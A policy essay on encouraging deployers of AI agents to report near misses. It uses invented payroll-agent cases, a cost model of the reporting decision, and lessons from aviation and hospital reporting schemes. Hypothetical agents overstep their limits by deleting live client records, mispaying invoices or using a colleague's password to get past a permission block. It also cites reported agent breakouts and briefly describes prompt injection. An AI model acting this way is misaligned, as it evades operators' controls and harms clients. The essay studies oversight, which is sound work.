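# Getting Companies That Deploy AI Agents to Report Near Misses

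## What an agent near miss is and why a company may not report it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending emails, paying invoices, editing files or running code, usually without a person approving each step. An agent near miss is an event in which an agent almost caused harm or almost escaped its operator's limits. Aviation and medicine have collected near-miss reports for decades because a weakness tends to show up several times before it hurts anyone. Hoefer (2026) makes the same case for AI in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, arguing that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals a single failure.

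The hard part with agent near misses is getting companies to report them. Usually only the company running the agent knows that anything happened, and it has reasons to keep quiet. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report an agent that has broken out and hacked somebody, let alone one that almost did. So reporting mostly depends on whether the company wants to. Policymakers and researchers have suggested encouraging companies to report through public credit, reputation or legal protection, all of which other industries have tried. How well any of these could work for agents depends on what counts as a near miss, who can see one, and what a company could lose by reporting it.

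### The official definitions

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a definition of a near miss in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document lists ten voluntary practices, aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies add that the practices "may also apply to deployers", meaning the organisations that put such agents to work.

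The agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, throughout to mean artificial intelligence in general, rather than a machine far cleverer than any human, so an "SI control incident" is an AI control incident. An executive order of 29 September 2026, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal agencies to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing statutory definition of AI and is therefore broad enough to include a spam filter. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the legal definitions remain unchanged for now.

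In a control incident, an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise a policy, control or security measure. The operator must have imposed that measure to define the agent's task or maintain human oversight, but implicit policies count too. The event need not harm anyone outside the company or involve hacking, and it can happen in development, testing or everyday use. The agencies' examples include making payments, contacting outsiders and moving physical machinery without authorisation.

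A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so they do not count the injection as the primary cause of a control incident.

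Other definitions are based on harm instead of control. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define incidents to include both events that caused real-world harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. They found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The two approaches can classify the same event differently, as a few examples show.

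### Three invented events

Imagine a payroll company that runs an agent to handle its bills and its databases.

Suppose a contractor sends an invoice for $4,800. The agent misplaces the decimal point and tries to pay $48,000, but a spending limit of $10,000 per payment blocks it. Had the payment gone through, it would have been an unauthorised transaction of the kind the agencies list. The blocked payment is probably a near miss, because the same error on a $900 invoice would produce a payment of $9,000, which the limit would allow. But a company that preferred not to count it as one could plausibly argue that the control worked.

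If a fraudster had planted an instruction in the invoice telling the agent to pay $48,000, the bank would see the same refusal, but the event would be classified differently because an adversary directed it. The company can't tell which kind of event occurred until someone reviews what the agent read.

Next, an engineer asks the agent to tidy up a test database. The agent tries to delete the live payroll records of the company's clients, but fails because its account has no permission to delete. This looks like a clearer near miss, but how to interpret it depends on why the permission was missing. If the engineer withheld it on purpose, as the agencies recommend, then a safeguard worked. If somebody forgot to grant it and would soon have done so, the company got lucky, and the risk was highly foreseeable. If the agent responded by finding and using a colleague's password, the event would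 not be a near miss, even if no records were deleted.

Suppose instead that the agent has permission to delete the records. It deletes them, and an engineer restores them from the previous night's backup within the hour, before any client notices. Under the agencies' definition, this is a control incident if the deletion counts as significant, because the agent did something uninstructed and went outside its task, even though the backup later repaired the damage. Under a definition based on harm, the same event could pass as a near miss. A company that wants to list few incidents has a motive to prefer the harm-based definition.

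The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. Some threshold is unavoidable, since an agent doing office work probably runs into refused requests all day. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, argues that near misses should generally be reported voluntarily, and that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Mandatory reporting would burden its members, so their preference is no surprise, but the worry about volume is real. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, instead recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses.

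### Who sees what

The developer is the company that trains the AI model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, so an AI company that uses its own agents is both. Tool providers, such as a bank, a database host or an email service, run the services the agent acts through. There may also be an affected party.

In the payroll example, the company is the deployer, and it holds nearly all the relevant information: the agent's instructions, its permissions, the record of what it tried, and the knowledge of what it was supposed to do. Without knowing what the agent was supposed to do, nobody can tell whether an action was uninstructed. The bank sees a declined payment, one of many that day, the database host sees a permission error, and the clients whose records were almost lost see nothing.

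The developer knows how the model works and could in principle read what passed between the model and the deployer's systems, but in practice its access depends on the contract. By default, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved business customers can opt out. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that for customers with "zero data retention", the company keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. The same post acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposed solution, an automated system that sends the company a narrow safety signal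 without the underlying text. At the time, Anthropic insisted on 30 days of retention for business users of its strongest models, but it has since announced a less strict arrangement that would leave the data on the customer's own servers or a cloud provider's.

Even a developer with full logs would mostly look for customers who misuse the model, and a payroll agent's misplaced decimal point doesn't look like misuse. Some deployers buy the model through an intermediary. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud provider is the data processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and on Google Cloud's managed version. Other deployers run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, so the developer receives nothing. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that agents and open models like these urgently need independent incident reporting.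 They estimate that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were already in circulation by early 2026.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group the information an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Developers and deployers may hold information of these kinds that nobody else can get. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) said the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users still need to be clarified.

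### The reporting decision

Say the payroll company has found the blocked deletion in its logs and is deciding whether to tell anyone outside. A simple way to model the choice is that it reports if

**c + R − b < q × S**

where

- **c** is the cost of preparing the report;
- **R** is the expected loss from reporting, through lawsuits, regulators' attention and departing customers;
- **b** is the benefit of the credit it gets for reporting;
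- **q** is the chance that the event comes out anyway;
- **S** is the loss if it does, including the extra anger at a company that kept quiet.

The left side is the net cost of reporting and the right side is the expected cost of silence. In an example with invented numbers, preparing the report costs $50,000, the expected loss from reporting is $400,000 and the credit is worth $50,000. The chance of the event coming out anyway is 5%, and the loss if it does is $5 million. Reporting costs a net $400,000 and silence has an expected cost of $250,000, so the company stays silent. The table changes one number at a time.

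| Change | Net cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $250,000 | Silence |
| Halve R to $200,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | Report |
| Double q to 10% | $400,000 | $500,000 | Report |
| Double b to $100,000 | $350,000 | $250,000 | Silence |

Credit alone would change the decision only if it were worth more than $200,000, over four times its starting value. Making the report free to prepare would not change the decision by itself either.

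These results depend on the invented numbers, and a company with a small R and a large b would get a different result. Still, there is reason to think R is often the largest term. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that these details could be as useful to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

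Preparing a report takes work. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's memory and every access to it, its tools, its degree of autonomy and a step-by-step trace of its actions. They expect the description of the agent to be usable for events that the AI itself caused, too. Much of this material may contain customers' personal data or trade secrets, so somebody has to review it before the company shares it. The company may also no longer have the material. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it does not specify fields for tool calls or changes to memory.

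The best evidence on how companies decide whether to report comes from ordinary cyber-attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that listed US companies disclosed between 2010 and 2015 with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a disclosure, and by 3.56% in the month after outsiders exposed a withheld attack. Part of the difference may be investors' reaction to the concealment, but part of it reflects greater damage, because the withheld attacks were also more severe. Companies more readily disclosed the milder attacks, which is a clear example of strategic reporting, or choosing what, when and how to report for one's own benefit.

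From the two market reactions, the researchers estimated that managers disclose once there is about a 40% chance that investors already believe an attack has happened. This estimate measures present suspicion, so it differs somewhat from q, the chance of later discovery, and it comes from a model rather than from asking managers. The pattern still fits the inequality. If investors half suspect the truth, the share price has already fallen somewhat, so disclosure lowers it less. Disclosing firms also had more analysts following them, which raises the chance of discovery, and they faced a higher risk of litigation, which the researchers say makes withholding more costly. Companies that stay silent usually say the attack was immaterial, but the researchers think the true reason is probably lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically.

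The inequality leaves out at least two things. First, a company can wait, which is often attractive because the facts are still coming in. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about an agent's breach of a Medicare portal. Second, individual people make the company's decisions. The engineer who misconfigured the account and the lawyer who would defend the case both feel R keenly, while whoever might enjoy the credit probably isn't involved in the decision.

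### Why near misses are harder to get than accidents

The cyber-attacks on Target and LinkedIn in the 2018 research came to light because people outside each company had the evidence and a reason to use it. Customers and card companies noticed the theft at Target, a retailer, and the hackers who had stolen 6.5 million LinkedIn passwords posted them online.

In a near miss, no client has lost records to complain about and no thief has stolen records to boast about, so q is low, possibly well below the 5% in the example. S is probably smaller as well, because "company almost lost your data" is a weaker headline than "company lost your data". R is also smaller when nobody has suffered a loss to sue over, but regulators and customers would still learn from a report that the company's controls are weak, and the report could be used in a later case as proof that the company knew this.

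Now suppose the same invented payroll company has an accident: the agent destroys the records, there is no backup, and clients start phoning. If q is 60% and S is still $5 million, the expected cost of staying silent is $3 million. Reporting would cost about half as much even if R were four times as large, at $1.6 million. The company therefore reports the accident but not the near miss, even though the same weakness was behind both.

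Once the payroll company has found the blocked deletion, it can fix its own permissions without filing a report, so the report's benefits go to others. Suppose the report would save each of 100 other deployers $10,000, which is also an invented figure. The total benefit of $1 million would exceed the $400,000 cost, but the company doesn't count that benefit when deciding whether to report. Some of it may even go to competitors. Economists would call this a positive externality, and the standard prediction is that companies will supply too little of whatever produces it.

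### Not looking, and not writing it down

So far we have assumed that the payroll company knows about its near miss, but it could also arrange not to know. If nobody reviews the agent's failed actions, the company has nothing to report or conceal. This also reduces S, since the public tends to judge a cover-up more harshly than ignorance. Underreporting, the gap between the events that happened and the events reported, therefore comes both from companies that know and say nothing and from companies that never checked. The two look the same from outside. Matias and Zhang report that after an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026 went wrong and compromised another company's systems, other developers quickly identified similar incidents of their own that they had not previously discovered or disclosed.

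A company that doesn't look for near misses also misses the warning they provide, and the next event may be an accident. A sensible company would therefore want to look, but doing so creates records. The federal practices call for preserved evidence, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. These are good engineering, but an opposing lawyer could use any of them against the company.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, says that companies and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers when they want to limit liability, and that they suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and says there is no reason to think AI will be immune. Legal privilege, a rule that keeps a document out of court proceedings, is a partial solution. It can make a company more willing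 to investigate, but the company must keep a document confidential for it to stay privileged, which makes the findings awkward to share with the rest of the industry.

Even a generous reward for reporting cannot get a company to report an event that nobody recorded, and it may do little if the legal department advised against examining the event.

### Credit, reputation and safe harbour

People who propose ways to encourage reporting often run credit, reputation and legal protection together. They act on different terms of the inequality.

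Credit, which raises b, is what a company gains from a particular report, such as public thanks, its name on a bulletin, or an advantage when a customer chooses a supplier. Each extra dollar of credit adds a full dollar to b, but the amounts may well be small compared with the cost of a lawsuit.

A safe harbour, which is a rule that reduces or removes penalties or liability for those who report under set conditions, lowers R. Each dollar it takes off R also counts in full, and R may be the largest number in the sum. In the invented example, any safe harbour that brought R below $250,000 would be enough. However, it covers only the losses named in its terms. A promise from one regulator does not bind a customer's lawyers, and no law can stop clients from leaving.

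Reputation mainly raises S, because a company known for candour has more to lose when a concealed event surfaces. But S is multiplied by q, so when q is 5%, an extra dollar of reputational damage adds five cents to the expected cost of silence. S would have to rise from $5 million to more than $8 million to change the decision, or to more than $40 million if q were 1%. Reputation therefore does least to encourage reporting of events that are unlikely to come out, such as near misses. It can also discourage reporting, because customers who see a long list of reported near misses may conclude that the company is careless, and that fear belongs in R.

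Keeping the terms apart helps in reading actual proposals. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests "liability protections or regulatory 'good faith' credits" for firms that disclose near misses, as if the two were interchangeable. But liability protection lowers R, while a regulator's good-faith credit adds to b unless it also reduces a future penalty. In the example above, a modest change to R worked where doubling b failed. The tools can also conflict. De-identification, which means removing details that would show who filed a report or whom it concerns, lowers R by hiding the company's name, but it also means nobody can thank the company in public.

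None of the three changes q much. Changing it takes somebody outside the company who can see what happened and is free to talk. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) describes two small organisations, Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, that published accounts on the same day after Trajectory Labs' test agents had probed Epoch's website. He attributes their openness to each being certain that the other would publish. This is a single case, and Neely acknowledges that both also had reputational reasons to be open. But Epoch had something to report, whereas the payroll company's clients do not, because their records are all still in place.

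## Aviation: protection from penalties and an independent body to receive reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, narrowly missed the mountain and landed safely. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for sending a detailed warning to pilots at other airlines.

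The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA can fine people and suspend their licences, and it recognised that these powers would put people off using the system, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA has no such powers, and it bars the system's analysts and managers from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

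### What happens to a report

A pilot who misreads an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude for a minute, without a collision, can report the error under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the reports are processed.

1. The pilot fills in a form, almost always online. An identity strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details. To qualify for protection, the pilot must send the report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when they learned or should have learned of it.
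2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the name still attached. Accident reports go to the accident investigators and the FAA, also with the name.
3. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever has the authority to fix it.
4. Analysts choose some reports for fuller study. They may phone the pilot to clarify what happened.
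5. NASA returns the identity strip to the pilot, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. It deletes anything that could identify the pilot or other people in the report, puts the de-identified version of selected reports in a public database, and destroys the originals.

The alerts can concern mundane problems, and NASA cannot order anyone to fix them. In 2023 one alert led the FAA to find that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting. After another, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an "X" on pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway.

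The stamped strip matters if the FAA finds out about the altitude error some other way, perhaps from a controller. The FAA has promised not to seek the report from NASA or use it for enforcement, but it can still investigate using other evidence and may formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot can prove they filed the report on time and the case meets the other conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that the pilot is unqualified. The FAA also must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

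So the pilot gets two kinds of protection. Confidentiality keeps the expected loss from reporting (R in the reporting inequality) close to zero. The waiver works more like insurance, because it helps the pilot only if the FAA finds out about the event some other way. Suppose, hypothetically, that a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 and there is a 5% chance that the FAA finds out. Filing a report is then worth $1,000 to the pilot. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, submitted in 2025 to renew approval for the system, estimates that a report takes 30 minutes and values an airline pilot's time at $60 an hour, so a report costs the pilot about $30. If the chance of discovery were only 0.1%, the waiver would be worth $20, and a purely selfish pilot wouldn't file.

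Confidentiality has held up so far. The FAA says there has been no breach under NASA's management, which now covers half a century.

### Over 100,000 reports a year

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By 2023 the average was 8,841 a month, and NASA now says it usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. The count for February 2026 was below the usual level, at 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots.

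Reading these figures as accident rates would be a mistake, partly because the system excludes accidents. Reports also rose about 22-fold between the early days and 2023, though nobody thinks flying became that much more dangerous. They fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, probably more because fewer people flew during the pandemic than because flying became safer.

The number of reports also depends on how they are submitted. In its 2025 filing, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, 107,100 of them forwarded electronically by airlines that had already collected them from staff. An airline that connects its internal system to NASA's can therefore add thousands of reports even if incidents are no more frequent. Several people may also report the same event, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify or validate the reports.

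The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) objects that people choose whether to report, so the reports are not a random sample of events and cannot support statistically valid measures of safety. The Council also said nobody had shown that changes in the rate of lesser incidents predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents, which is a more awkward problem for anyone who wants to count near misses.

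The reports are still useful. The Council's example is an engine that fails during take-off. A crew that reacts quickly should be able to avoid an accident, and other crews could learn from how they did it. For this purpose, a detailed account of one incident is more useful than an accurate count of incidents. The same is true for agents. A deployer that files forty near-miss reports may have worse agents than one that files two, or it may read its logs more carefully, in which case a public ranking by number of reports would punish it for doing so.

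Skipping verification also keeps the system cheap. NASA puts the contract cost of processing at around $3 million a year, or about $24 per aviation report. The low budget means that staff look only briefly at much of the material. InvestigateWest, a news organisation, reported in an older article that staff fully processed only 20% of reports, and quoted the system's director as saying that funding had been flat since 1997.

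### Protection for people

The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects individuals. NASA states in its filing that the reports come from individuals rather than businesses, even when an airline forwards them. The FAA's waiver of penalties is valuable to pilots because they have personal licences to lose, but it does not stop an employer from disciplining them.

The US railways have a similar scheme, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which goes further by also protecting reporters from employment action. NASA again receives the reports, on behalf of the Federal Railroad Administration. Train drivers, conductors and other staff can use it if their railway has signed an agreement with the regulator. NASA lists protection from employment action alongside protection from fines and action against certificates. An engineer who misconfigured an AI agent has no licence for a government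 to suspend, so a promise from the employer may matter more than one from a regulator.

The railway scheme is much smaller. NASA expected it to receive about 4,000 reports a year at roughly the same total cost as the aviation system, or around $750 per report. A new scheme for AI agents would presumably also start small and have similar costs per report.

European law combines protection with a duty to report. Denmark's 2001 law on non-punitive reporting required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents and shielded them from punishment when they did. EU Regulation 376/2014 takes a similar approach across the Union, requiring pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and other aviation staff to report a set list of occurrences, normally within 72 hours. It also provides a voluntary channel for other hazards. Airlines must run both the mandatory and voluntary channels and pass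 relevant reports to the national authority. Airlines may not punish staff for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

In the reporting inequality, protection from penalties lowers R, and a legal duty to report raises S. If the duty falls on individual employees, a manager who wants to hide an event has to count on every employee who knows about it to break the law.

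### Protection for companies

For a deployer of AI agents, the closer match is a less famous FAA scheme, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. Here an airline, repair station or other regulated company tells the FAA that it has apparently broken a safety rule, and the FAA takes no action against it. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) sets five conditions:

1. The company notifies the FAA immediately, within 24 hours of detecting the violation at the latest, and before the FAA has learned of it by other means.
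2. The violation was neither intentional nor reckless.
3. It does not cast reasonable doubt on whether the company is qualified to operate.
4. The company took immediate action, satisfactory to the FAA, to stop whatever caused the violation.
5. The company has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix" with a schedule that satisfies the FAA. It must later audit itself to check that the fix worked.

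The timing rule removes most of the advantage of waiting to disclose a violation. The FAA ordinarily rejects a disclosure made during an investigation, in anticipation of one, or in connection with an accident. A company that waits to see whether anyone notices a violation may therefore lose the protection.

As an exception, the FAA can still accept a company's disclosure even if the agency first learned of the violation through the Aviation Safety Action Program, another voluntary scheme, in which airline employees report their own mistakes. Without this exception, an airline could lose its protection whenever an employee filed an honest report, and airlines would have a reason to discourage staff from filing.

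Protection is not guaranteed. If the FAA rejects a disclosure, it investigates, and it may use everything in the report as evidence, unless it rejected the report because there was no violation. If a company faces a $1 million fine and sees a 20% chance of rejection, its expected loss from disclosing is still $200,000, before counting any other consequences. A company would accept that risk if it expected the FAA to find out anyway, but might not if it thought it could keep the violation secret.

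The FAA gives up its own power to penalise the company, but the programme does not promise protection from lawsuits by passengers or business partners. It also shields correctly labelled disclosures from public release, so companies get no public credit for them.

The FAA's scheme is also for violations, which differ from near misses. Skipping an inspection is a violation even if the aircraft is in perfect condition, but the FAA has nothing to penalise if a frightening event broke no rule. Similarly, if the hypothetical payroll company's agent tries to delete client records and fails, the company may not have broken any law, in which case an equivalent AI programme would have no penalty to waive.

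### The Southwest Airlines case

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large piece of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for cracks at regular intervals. On 14 March 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed some of these checks, and told its principal maintenance inspector at the FAA the next day.

The rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft immediately and the inspector to make sure it did. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the inspector instead encouraged Southwest to make a formal voluntary disclosure, which would spare it any penalty. Under the FAA's rules at the time, a company whose disclosure qualified received a letter of correction instead of a fine. Southwest filed its disclosure on 19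 March, stating that it was now in compliance, and the FAA accepted it that day.

In the eight days after Southwest first notified the inspector, the 46 uninspected aircraft made another 1,451 flights with an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five. Counting from the first missed check, the aircraft had flown in violation of the order for up to nine months and carried about 6 million people.

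The department's Inspector General gave Congress further details in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008). The FAA inspector later confirmed that he had known Southwest's statement about grounding the aircraft was inaccurate. He could accept and close a disclosure without a manager's approval, and he did both in this case. The FAA did not obtain the tail numbers of the affected aircraft until November, so for eight months it could not check whether Southwest had listed them all. Southwest's "comprehensive fix" was to counsel its compliance staff on the importance of reading the orders properly and to add another employee.

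Southwest had also disclosed eight violations of four safety orders between December 2006 and March 2008, and the FAA had accepted five of the disclosures. Scovel warned that disclosure programmes could become "an easy amnesty path for perpetual safety violators".

The Southwest manager who handled both compliance with safety orders and voluntary disclosures was a former FAA inspector. He had reported to the same principal inspector at the FAA, and had moved from the FAA to Southwest in two weeks. The Inspector General called the relationship between the FAA and Southwest "overly collaborative" and thought that FAA managers had come to treat airlines, rather than passengers, as their customers.

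The programme's conditions were decent on paper. The FAA should have rejected Southwest's disclosure under them, because Southwest had not stopped the violation and its fix did not address the cause. The conditions failed because one person applied them and nobody checked his decisions.

Two other FAA inspectors exposed the affair. One had noticed a mechanic in Chicago repairing a crack on an aircraft that he believed Southwest had already reported. After he raised his concerns, someone lodged an anonymous complaint against him that was never substantiated, and the FAA took him off oversight duties for five months. An internal FAA review had found by April 2007 that the principal inspector was complicit, but the agency didn't begin enforcement against Southwest until November.

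In March 2008 the FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million. This would have been the largest fine ever against an airline, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine* (2008). Southwest said it would appeal and insisted that the missed inspections were "never a safety of flight issue". That is hard to reconcile with the cracks in five aircraft, since the FAA warned in its order that such cracks, if unrepaired, could cause the fuselage to break apart.

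The programme continued after the scandal. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Broken Government*, neither the Inspector General nor an expert panel wanted to scrap it. The Inspector General asked the FAA to have a second official review each disclosure, require proof that companies had fixed the underlying causes, rotate supervisory inspectors regularly, and impose a "cooling-off" period before former inspectors could deal with the agency on an airline's behalf. The FAA agreed to most of this but refused the rotation. It also announced that senior airline officials would have to make the disclosures, according to Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses*.

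Today's rules reflect some of these lessons. A 2012 law requires the FAA to check whether an inspector has already found, or the company has already disclosed, a violation with the same root cause. The FAA's *Interim Guidance for Accepting a Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026) lets participating airlines handle disclosures through their own safety management systems, but a senior FAA manager must agree before a disclosure is accepted and again before it is closed. FAA inspectors get access to the airline's system to check the cause and the fix, and the airline cannot bind them with a non-disclosure agreement.

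An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position as the FAA's Southwest office. It would need people who understand agents, most of whom work for the companies it would oversee, and it would depend on those companies for information. Confidential disclosures make this worse, because outsiders cannot see whether the regulator is being too lenient.

### Copying aviation for AI

In a 2023 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a near-miss reporting system for AI modeled on aviation's. Existing lists of AI incidents depend on media reports, and journalists rarely hear about near misses. Shrishak therefore wanted developers, designers and deployers to have incentives to report them through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system. The Shared AI Findings Exchange also uses aviation as its model.

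The most obvious problem with the analogy is that pilots are on the plane, so they have a personal interest in getting hazards corrected. A pilot who reports a confusing chart may have to use it again next week. If the payroll company's agent deletes its clients' records, the clients' employees may go unpaid while everyone at the payroll company still gets their salary. The company could lose customers, but that is a weaker motive to fix the problem than the risk of dying in a crash.

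This objection needs qualifying, because an airline's managers are mostly not on the plane either, and Southwest kept flying uninspected aircraft even though a crash would have been terrible for the company. Some deployers also carry most of the risk themselves, for example when an agent has access only to the company's own code, so they have plenty of reason to prevent accidents. Whether they have a reason to *report* depends more on who can fix the problem. The payroll company can correct its own permissions, but if the weakness is in the AI model or the bank's payment interface, it needs the developer or the bank to act, and a report might get them to do so. Near misses that someone else has to fix are probably the easiest to collect voluntarily.

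Aviation also has more witnesses. When two aircraft pass too close, either crew might report it, and often a controller might too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study estimating that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, with at least ten additional sources supplementing the main one. A pilot who doesn't report an altitude error has to worry that somebody else will, which makes the FAA's waiver valuable. If only the deployer can see a blocked deletion, the chance of discovery may be closer to the 0.1% in the earlier example, where the waiver was worth less than the half-hour needed to file.

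Companies that deploy agents also face few penalties that could be waived, because most agent near misses in the US fall under no regulator comparable to the FAA. A legislature could pass broader protection, or first create duties and penalties and then offer relief from them, as aviation does.

Confidentiality would transfer better, though not perfectly. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so removing a name and a few details hides the reporter fairly well. A description of an unusual agent, its tools and its task might identify a single company. NASA also destroys the original reports, but anyone investigating an agent would often want the full logs. A short anonymized account could still support a useful warning, such as "agents given this database tool tend to delete the wrong table", but it might not be enough to establish why this happens.

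Wei and Heim add that learning from incidents and holding companies accountable for them tend to require opposite designs, since people won't confess to an agency that may fine them. They suggest separate systems may be necessary. US aviation has gone far in separating the two, with at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers alongside the FAA's ordinary enforcement.

Most of those programmes take reports from employees, which may be the feature most worth copying. If an engineer at the payroll company could spend half an hour writing a report and send it to an independent body, they would not have to wait for the legal department to decide that reporting was in the company's interest. But they would be passing on their employer's confidential information, and would need protection from being sued or fired for it. A waiver of government fines does not provide that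 protection.

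## Hospitals: legal privilege and the events that still go unreported

The aviation programmes mostly protect people and companies from a regulator. A hospital that investigates a mistake also worries that the injured patient's lawyer will get hold of the investigation and use it in court. In 2005 Congress tried to remove that worry with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which creates a legal privilege for safety reports that hospitals share with an approved outside body. Hospitals are also a good place to see how much goes unreported, because they record every patient's treatment and outsiders can search those records for harm that nobody reported.

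### What the Act protects

The Act calls the approved bodies patient safety organisations. They collect reports from hospitals, analyse them and suggest improvements. They can be private or public, but not insurers, regulators or accreditors. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) counted 108 of them in 2023 (*The Patient Safety Organization Program*, 2025). They receive no federal money for this work, and hospitals choose whether to join one.

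The privilege covers data and analysis that a hospital produces for its patient safety organisation and then reports to it. With limited exceptions, nobody can obtain this material for a lawsuit. The privilege does not cover original documents, such as medical records and bills.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds badly. The patient's lawyer can still get the medical record, which shows the dose, the blood tests and the emergency treatment. The hospital later analyses the error and concludes that two vials looked alike and that the ward was short of staff. If it wrote that analysis for the patient safety organisation and sent it there, the lawyer can't get it. For an AI agent, the activity log would correspond to the medical record, and the company's root-cause analysis would be the part to protect.

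State courts have narrowed the privilege by considering why hospitals created a document. *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations*, by the law firm Mitchell Williams, explains that courts have held that hospitals did not create records solely for a patient safety organisation if state regulations required those records anyway. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a family suing over a patient's injuries requested the hospital's adverse incident reports, which Florida's constitution entitles patients to see. The hospital claimed that the 2005 Act made the reports privileged, but the Florida Supreme Court disagreed because state law already required hospitals to create and keep them.

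Under the ruling, a state that requires incident reports may strip them of the federal privilege. Other courts have limited the exception and protected reports that were sent to a patient safety organisation and that no state law required. The same conflict could arise with AI agents if one law required incident reports and another made them privileged, unless the second law specified which should prevail.

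A hospital that isn't sure a court will uphold the privilege has a reason not to report, as does an airline that isn't sure the FAA will accept its disclosure. HHS OIG found that some hospitals avoid joining patient safety organisations for fear of litigation, while others join but hold back reports. State inspectors have sometimes asked hospitals for privileged documents, which probably made hospitals more reluctant to report.

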